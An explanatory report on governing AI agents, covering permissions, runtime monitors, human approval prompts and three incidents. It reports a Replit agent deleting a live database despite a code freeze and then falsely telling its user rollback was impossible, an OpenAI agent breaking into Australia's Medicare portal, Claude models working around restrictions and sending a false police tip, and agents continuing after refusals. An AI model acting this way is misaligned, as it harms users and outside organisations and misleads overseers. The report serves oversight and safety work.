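# Governing AI agents: control towers, human checkpoints and national frameworks

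## How an AI agent differs from a chatbot, and what has to be governed

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a user's goal. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, update records, send email and run payrolls. Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, checking what it does and settling who is responsible for the result. Most of that work falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, even if another organisation built it. Model developers, software vendors and governments set many of the terms.

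The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes agents by their common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from chatbots by a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs human input.

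### What chatbot review takes for granted

A chatbot receives text and returns text. Its developer tests the underlying model before release, often by trying to provoke harmful answers. Filtering software then screens its answers for content such as personal data or hate speech. Finally, the user reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

All of these checks apply to text, and they suffice only because nothing happens until somebody acts on it. If a chatbot gives the wrong account number for a supplier, the user must still open the bank's website, type in the number and confirm the payment, and may notice the mistake at any point. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools lists the steps and the person becomes "its hands". Granados regards this as a waste of the person's time, and it often is, but it is also a safeguard that nobody had to design.

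A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, though people do act on bad answers. An agent can act without that check. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the research, describe model outputs that trigger a database query, edit a code repository or move a physical instrument. A filter can still screen the text of such outputs, but it may miss a payment order to the wrong supplier, which reads much like a correct one. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, classify agentic systems separately from general-purpose models because the two differ in properties that matter to government, including accountability.

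### The parts of an agent

According to IMDA, an agent shares three parts with a simple chatbot application: a model that does the reasoning, instructions in ordinary language that set its role and limits, and memory that holds information from earlier in the task or from previous sessions. An agent adds planning, tools and protocols. The model plans the steps a task needs and uses tools to read files, change databases or make payments. Protocols are the standard formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. IMDA also counts controls and logging among the usual parts, though a deployer can leave them weak.

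To act on other systems, a model produces a tool call, which is a request to outside software to read a file, update a record or make a payment. The model cannot carry out the request by itself, so ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, does so. Anyone who wants to govern the agent can place a check between the request and its execution.

Agents make many of their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and has since given it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. A sample request on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) contains only a protocol version, the name of a tool ("search"), the search term ("otters"), and the name and version of the application making the request. It does not identify the person on whose behalf the search runs. A deployer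 that wants to know this has to find out by other means, such as the authorisation standards that developers are now building into MCP.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, in its 28 July revision, makes tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It also includes a warning that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST"), so a product can use the protocol and run tool calls without asking anyone.

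Testing the model alone covers only part of an agent, because what an agent can do depends heavily on its surroundings. A weak model with broad credentials can do more damage than a strong one with read-only access. Zhu and Cai propose assessing the whole configured system, which includes the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They exclude the people affected by its actions from that system, since a customer or patient may bear the consequences without having delegated any authority.

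### One task, step by step

Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. Spelled out as a sequence, the work looks like this:

1. The agent opens each photo and reads off the vendor and the amount.
2. It assigns each expense to a category.
3. It submits the claims through the company's expense system.
4. The system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap.
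5. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks the employee whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.
6. With permission, it reads the policy, revises its plan and tries again.

Steps 1 and 6 include tool calls that read company information, and step 3 changes a company record. A human checkpoint is a defined point at which an agent must stop until a person approves, changes or rejects its next action. Step 5 is a human checkpoint only if the harness forces the agent to stop there. If the agent asks for approval without being forced to, the employee cannot count on it asking next time.

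If the agent misreads an $18 taxi fare as $180, the wrong figure will already be in the expense system by the time the agent reports that the claims have been submitted. That message would be true, so a reviewer who read nothing else would miss the error.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is easily confused with its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools, and its permissions on them, allow it to take. Its autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps and how little a person is involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software-engineering agent.

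| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |
| Less autonomy | Lists file directories; needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |

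The table shows two ways to make the most powerful version safer. A deployer can remove permissions, which limits the damage the agent can do however badly it reasons, or keep them and require a person or a fixed procedure to decide each step. Having a person decide takes their attention every time the agent runs. For a deployer short of competent reviewers, removing permissions is usually the better choice, although the agent can then do less work.

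Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that has up-to-date documentation may not need general web search. The rule is hardest to apply to computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would and can do almost everything the logged-in person could.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A deployer can either tell an agent not to do something or make it impossible for the agent to do it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent instructed never to email customer data without approval. The instruction makes a violation less likely, but it does not stop the email if the model produces the tool call anyway. A deterministic control, which is a limit enforced by fixed rules in software outside the model, can stop it, for example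 by blocking the agent from sending any email.

A model may misread its instructions, or an attacker may override them by prompt injection, which means hiding commands in material the agent processes, such as a customer's support ticket. Instructions may also be lost when an agent on a long task compresses earlier material to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that a compression method tuned to keep task-relevant information may not keep a safety constraint that hasn't come up recently.

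IMDA therefore prefers deterministic controls, especially for higher-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which takes so many forms that another model may detect it better. Fixed rules also have gaps, so an agent may get around one without breaking it. OpenAI researchers pointed out in 2023 that an agent barred from some action might email a person and persuade them to take it instead.

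### Why the sequence becomes the object of review

Permissions can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions, which is the main reason agents need a different kind of review. For example, an agent preparing a report might read a confidential customer database and later email the report to someone outside the company. It has permission for both actions, and neither is suspicious alone, but together they may be a leak. Kaptein and colleagues argue from cases like this that governance should apply to the agent's path, the ordered record of what it has done so far, together with the action it proposes next.

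In their second example, a financial firm has one agent that advises clients and another that trades, and an information barrier is supposed to keep them apart. The advisory agent reads details of a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and only someone who can see both paths can tell that restricted information may have crossed the barrier.

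Reviewing paths calls for runtime controls, which are checks applied while the agent is working, before or as an action takes effect. Kaptein and colleagues propose a function that takes the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate policy. The proposal is conceptual and has no experiments, and they list calibrating the probabilities as an open problem. The argument that single-step checks miss some violations does not depend on solving the calibration problem.

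Software for such checks goes by several names. A gateway is software that an agent's tool calls must pass through, and it can block or log them. A control plane sets and enforces policy for many agents from one place, separate from the agents' own work. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* contrasts it with the "data plane", where agents run their tasks. A control tower is a control plane, or part of one, used mainly to list, monitor and manage all of an organisation's agents. Forrester, a research firm that rates such products, says in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* that the control plane is separate because oversight has to remain available when an agent behaves unpredictably.

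None of this governs the model's reasoning. *Agent Gateway Policy* (2026), a draft technical standard, expressly excludes from its controls how an agent reasons, plans or selects a tool. A gateway also can't check traffic that bypasses it. An agent that can write and run code could, in principle, write its own function for sending email instead of using the monitored one.

### How errors compound

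Longer sequences also give errors more chances. Let *p* be the probability that a single step is right and *N* the number of steps. If every step must be right, and steps succeed or fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, written *p*^*N*. At 99% a step:

- 20 steps all succeed with probability 0.99^20, about 82%;
- 50 steps all succeed with probability 0.99^50, about 61%;
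- the figure falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate.

For a 50-step task to succeed nine times in ten, each step would need to be right about 99.8% of the time.

The formula is a baseline but a poor forecast, because it assumes that errors are final and independent of each other. An agent may notice a failed step and repair it, and one mistake can make the next more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in an agent's working material, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The final result can be entirely consistent even though it is wrong.

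Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of being corrected, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the practical lesson for a deployer is that catching errors can be worth more than using a slightly better AI model.

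Agents often catch their errors when something alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most configurations eventually recovered from explicit error messages, though one repeated a rejected request 468 times along the way. They did worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failure on long tasks to an early uncaught mistake rather than a higher rate of mistakes.

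Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, and an AI model annotated the runs. Still, the findings suggest that the log often already contains the information a monitor would need.

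### Speed, reversal and data

An agent can take several actions in the time a supervisor needs to read about one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people supervised agents in early 2026. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as steps multiply.

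The figures are only partly reassuring. Claude made the classifications, and 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. More important, Anthropic could examine calls only one at a time, so a harmless database read followed by a harmful email would count as two separate calls.

An agent's actions are often hard to undo. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not unsend its messages, and a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. An agent can also repeat a payment if the first one goes through but the confirmation is lost. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries of this kind duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Conventional software attaches a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. This control is deterministic and requires nothing of the model. In another benchmark, LIMBO, such keys cut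 duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Access to sensitive data can make any error or attack more harmful, since an agent can alter records as well as leak them. Several agents working together can also fail in ways that a single agent would not. IMDA gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them, even though both are doing their jobs.

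### Six questions for any agent

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that went wrong without an attacker or an exotic malfunction. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and waited for 81 turns, until the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

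Each thing that went wrong points to a question a deployer could have asked beforehand.

1. What may the agent do? A task that required sending one message came with the power to rename users.
2. Under whose identity does it act? An agent identity is a unique, verifiable credential that shows which agent acted and on whose behalf. This agent could change the name on its own account.
3. When must a person approve? No human checkpoint stood before the change to the user directory. Adding checkpoints everywhere would bring its own trouble, because people asked too often stop paying attention (approval fatigue) and over-trust a system that has worked well before (automation bias).
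4. What does the deployer record and watch? A log of 201 events existed. Nothing in the run acted on what it showed.
5. How can someone stop the agent or reverse what it did? The run simply ended, and resetting the agent would not have restored the account name.
6. Who answers for the result? In a simulation nobody has to. In a real company the software vendor, the administrator who granted the access and the employee who set the task could each point at the others.

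In 2023 OpenAI published an early attempt to answer most of these questions, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues propose seven practices: checking that an agent suits its task, limiting what it can do and requiring approvals, setting cautious defaults, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable and keeping it interruptible. They illustrate the problem of responsibility with an agent that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this. They want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but make no firm recommendation about who that should be.

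*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) soon took up the distinction between systems that act in the world and systems that only produce outputs. MCP followed later that year. By 2026, Singapore had a framework written specifically for agents, and vendors were selling control planes. In the evidence Zhu and Cai reviewed up to August 2026, the growth in what agents can reach is better documented than their ability to recover from errors, act only with proper authority or have their work independently verified.

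## Three incidents and the control each one lacked

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and a month later one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder tip to a police website in Philadelphia. Nobody has found lasting damage from any of them, but the answers to the six questions are poor in each case. The coding agent had access it did not need for its work. The other two agents acted on organisations that had no part in the task, and the companies running them took weeks to notice.

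### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software from a plain-language description. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts and posting about the experiment on X. He said he had put the project under a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

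The agent ran a command that wiped the live database anyway. It wrote to Lemkin that it had deleted records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies against his instructions, and gave "panic" at an empty query result as the reason. Lemkin published the messages, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The reason is less certain, because a model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may not describe the actual cause.

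The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he tried and the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Masad wrote on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this "should never be possible". Programmers try out changes in development, while production is the live version with the real data. Software teams normally use separate databases and credentials for each. Here the agent could write to the real data while working in development, and the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Lemkin complained that the product gave him no way to enforce it.

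Replit's main remedy was to separate development and production databases automatically. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything, easier restoration from backups, a refund and a post-mortem. The separation is a deterministic control because it leaves the agent without a credential for the live database. The planning mode does what Lemkin wanted the freeze to do. Backups don't prevent this kind of incident, but they limited the damage.

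A fixed limit would therefore have prevented this incident, and the main failure was one of permissions. There was also no human checkpoint before the destructive command. Separating development from the live system does not remove the need for one, because changes must eventually reach it and someone has to decide when. That decision comes up far less often than the hundreds of small edits in a day's coding, which limits approval fatigue.

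### The Medicare portal, June 2026

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia runs the portal and is responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme.

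OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company also said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI both developed and deployed the model, so no customer or vendor shared responsibility for what the agent could access.

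Both sides agree that the agent got in and took non-public files, but how far it went is less certain. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept any lasting access. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Neither statement rules out such access, and OpenAI was reviewing its own agent. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems.

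The delay angered the Australian government more than the damage did. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to another Information Age article. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports his objection to the late disclosure, which he also raised with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The tabled documents and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports, together show where the delays occurred.

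| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a written record of the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
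| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

For up to 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out while reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had begun the review after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apparently no monitor had raised the alarm in June, although the agent had already tried and failed to get restricted data from another agency. A check on the agent's whole path, of the kind that Kaptein and colleagues propose, could have used that attempt as grounds to stop the run before it reached the portal.

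OpenAI knew for at least another 29 days without telling the Australians. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. There are reasons not to send a foreign government half-understood warnings, but Services Australia only needed to know which portal was affected and roughly what was wrong with it to start repairs. OpenAI could presumably have told it that much in August.

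Services Australia also lost time. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. A weekend passed before they began to validate the report. The agency's share of the delay was still much smaller than OpenAI's, and OpenAI could have phoned to report its own agent's break-in.

A fixed limit could have prevented the breach, although it is harder to specify than the one Replit needed. Giving the agent saved copies of public pages instead of internet access would have been enough. An allowlist, a common and narrower rule that names the sites an agent may contact, might not have been, because a list for research on medical spending could easily have included a public statistics portal. The rule would also have had to restrict what the agent could send to each site. Services Australia could have set its own limit by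 repairing the flaw, which would have kept out this agent and any human attacker who found it.

Permissions, monitoring and notification all failed, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a person had to approve anything. OpenAI apologised on 28 September, five days after Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and set out new internal measures, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. They include immediate reporting of incidents, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The same article quotes a consultant, Des Viranna, who objects that the commitments came after the event and only because a parliament asked. They did come after the event, but the second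 point is a little unfair, since OpenAI had already outlined changes in its September apology. Albanese called the company "very constructive and open" once the breach was public. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The Philadelphia tip, July 2026

Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the open-ended job of generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performing them. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that takes tips from the public, and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes this account to both Anthropic and the police.

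The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so no detective spent time on it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the notice, sorts such cases into four categories. In three, Claude got past technical barriers. In the fourth, which includes the Philadelphia tip, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models broke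 into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic is right about the outcome, at least in Philadelphia. But the harm was small because the police website treated the message as spam, which was not Anthropic's doing. A more convincing tip might have reached an investigator. In its statement, the police department referred to "real victims, grieving families" and said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The department also called the delay "unacceptable", as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). These objections do not contradict Anthropic's assessment, because a company can cause little harm and still be wrong to have run the risk on somebody else's website.

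Outsiders have less information about the other cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and gave fewer details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the description "minimal" is mostly Anthropic's own judgement, whereas in Philadelphia the police checked their records and reported what they found.

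Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping as it should. This interpretation fits the tip badly, because on the published facts nothing blocked Haiku 4.5. Its instructions were to invent a task and carry it out, and it did both. Anthropic is changing its training to make misbehaviour less likely, but training a model to stop when it is blocked would not obviously help in a case like this one.

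A barrier would have been easy to build. Browsers generally use one type of request to fetch pages and another to submit forms, so ordinary software can block submissions while still letting pages load. The rule is imperfect, since it would also block some search boxes, and some badly designed sites change records when a page is fetched. But it would normally block a tip form. Anthropic could also have run the exercise on copies of the pages, or held every submission until a person approved it. There was good reason to block every form, because the pages were randomly selected and the model made up the tasks, so nobody could have known in advance which forms would matter.

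Anthropic has since gone further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This applies least privilege after the fact, but tests on saved pages are weaker evidence of how an agent behaves on the real web. The suspension also covers only tests, although the misbehaviour occurred in internal use as well, as Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

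### The time before anyone notices

Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly because he was both the agent's user and its victim. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had delegated nothing to an agent and had no reason to suspect that one was involved. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, even though its own security operations centre works around the clock. When an agent affects people or organisations that aren't using it, the company running it may be the only party whose logs connect the action to the agent, so if that company doesn't look, probably nobody will.

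Delay causes harm beyond what the agent did. The weakness in the Medicare portal stayed open to anyone else who might find it, even after OpenAI knew about it. A false tip can stay in police records until somebody relies on it. A company that does not know what its agent did has no reason to change the conditions that allowed it, so the next run starts with the same permissions.

Both companies had records of what their agents did, but no staff could read billions of runs. Software has to pick out the few that deserve attention, and what it finds depends on what it is set to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search in August 2026, after the company's first cybersecurity disclosures. Automated monitors searched transcripts of recent evaluations of pre-release models for cases where a model had escaped its test environment or the environment was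 misconfigured. The Philadelphia tip was already weeks old, but the search, as Anthropic describes it, would have missed it for two reasons. Haiku 4.5 was not a pre-release model, since it had been publicly available since the previous autumn. And sending a form over a web connection that a model is supposed to have is not an escape.

The same changes included a runtime control, a classifier (a model trained to recognise a particular kind of behaviour) that now monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behaviour it covers, this reduces the delay from weeks to almost nothing. The classifier can make mistakes, so it is not a deterministic control, and its stated scope has the same gap as the August search. A monitor based on consequences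 would be a useful addition because it could flag any run that sent information to an outside organisation, or that kept trying after a refusal, without having to determine whether the agent had escaped.

Notification is a separate problem from detection and cheaper to fix, because it requires a decision to notify and a number to call, while detection requires new software. Some governments are making notification a legal duty. OpenAI's promise of immediate reporting addresses only notification. If the company had kept such a promise in 2026, Services Australia would have heard at least 29 days earlier, but up to 54 days would still have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

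## Human approval in coding assistants

As far as the published accounts show, nobody had to approve the harmful action in any of the three incidents. Coding assistants offer some evidence of how much such a human checkpoint would have helped, because their users routinely approve agents' actions. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a developer's machine, and they can ask for approval first.

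A checkpoint can fail for different reasons. Automation bias comes from an agent's good record, so it can affect even the first prompt of the day, while approval fatigue grows with the number of prompts. A prompt may also omit information the reviewer needs, so that even someone fresh and sceptical can make the wrong decision. Asking for approval less often may reduce fatigue, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

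### What happens at a permission prompt

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a program, and the agent decides to run `python3 setup.py`, which executes a script (a file of instructions for the computer).

1. The model produces the command as a tool call. Nothing has run yet.
2. The harness looks for a rule that covers the command. An "allow" rule lets it run, a "deny" rule blocks it and an "ask" rule sends it to the developer. Products can differ in how they handle conflicting or missing rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes software in which the strictest matching rule wins and a missing rule leads to a prompt.
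3. The developer reads the prompt and approves or rejects the command.
4. The harness applies the answer for a certain time. GitHub's Copilot CLI and Codex separate approval of one action from approval that lasts for the session or longer, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out.
5. If the developer says no, the harness reports the refusal to the agent, which may try another way.

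A developer who accepts the routine-looking prompt at step 3 approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, uses this command as an example. It links 31 of the reports to prompts that gave users too little information and 80 to users who had switched prompts off.

A lasting approval at step 4 can permit much more than the developer intended. If the developer allows all future Python commands, the agent can write any Python program and run it without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) by June 2026. Many of the rules covered a whole programming language, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything.

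A refusal at step 5 covers less than people may expect, because it rejects one command and the agent may be free to pursue the same goal another way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after several refusals, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to let users reject a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, as well as a single action.

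### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and grouped their answers into themes. They used the themes to build a survey and analysed 115 responses, 107 of which covered permissions. The participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The percentages are also based on participants' own accounts of what they do.

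These developers also supervise agents in ways other than prompts. About half (50.5%) set limits beforehand, such as blocking certain directories or commands. While the agent is working, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Some do several of these, and 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) likewise found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that oversight begins with configuration and planning and continues through later checks.

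When asked for approval, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Most look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data. These priorities are sensible, provided that the prompt makes clear what kind of request it is.

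About a third of respondents (33.6%) admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure and should not by itself count as a preference. This matters for software that learns from past decisions, because if a developer hurriedly approves fifty deletions, the software may start deleting files without approval.

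### What usage records can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively. That may well be true, but the rates can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful.

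Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. But a developer may reject a plan simply because another design would be better, so the two rejection rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance.

People supervise coding assistants differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same data as showing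 that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

The Decoder's interpretation is more relevant to safety. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. When people do interrupt, the most common reason is to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions help steer the agent, but they are weak evidence that someone would stop a destructive command in the second before it runs.

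*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

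Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. But they did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents improved, approving more of their work was reasonable. Only an experiment in which the researcher knows which actions are bad can distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether people catch bad actions

Anthropic commissioned the largest such experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

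The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with agents. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, not from the same people as they tired. The testers' own work was also not at risk, and developers may take more care with real projects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing prompts with its automated reviewer.

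Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also do badly in very short sessions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so someone whose prompt shows only the last step has no reason to refuse.

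Hossain and colleagues divided the volunteers among four types of prompt, with 20 people seeing each.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
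| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the margin of error for the estimated 7.9 percentage point benefit over the plain log includes no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

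Yan tested 113 people who did not work in software, the likely users of agents for email, travel and shopping. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of this overreach. Some of them may have approved an action because they liked it, since 30 of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the phone call, they allowed 32%.

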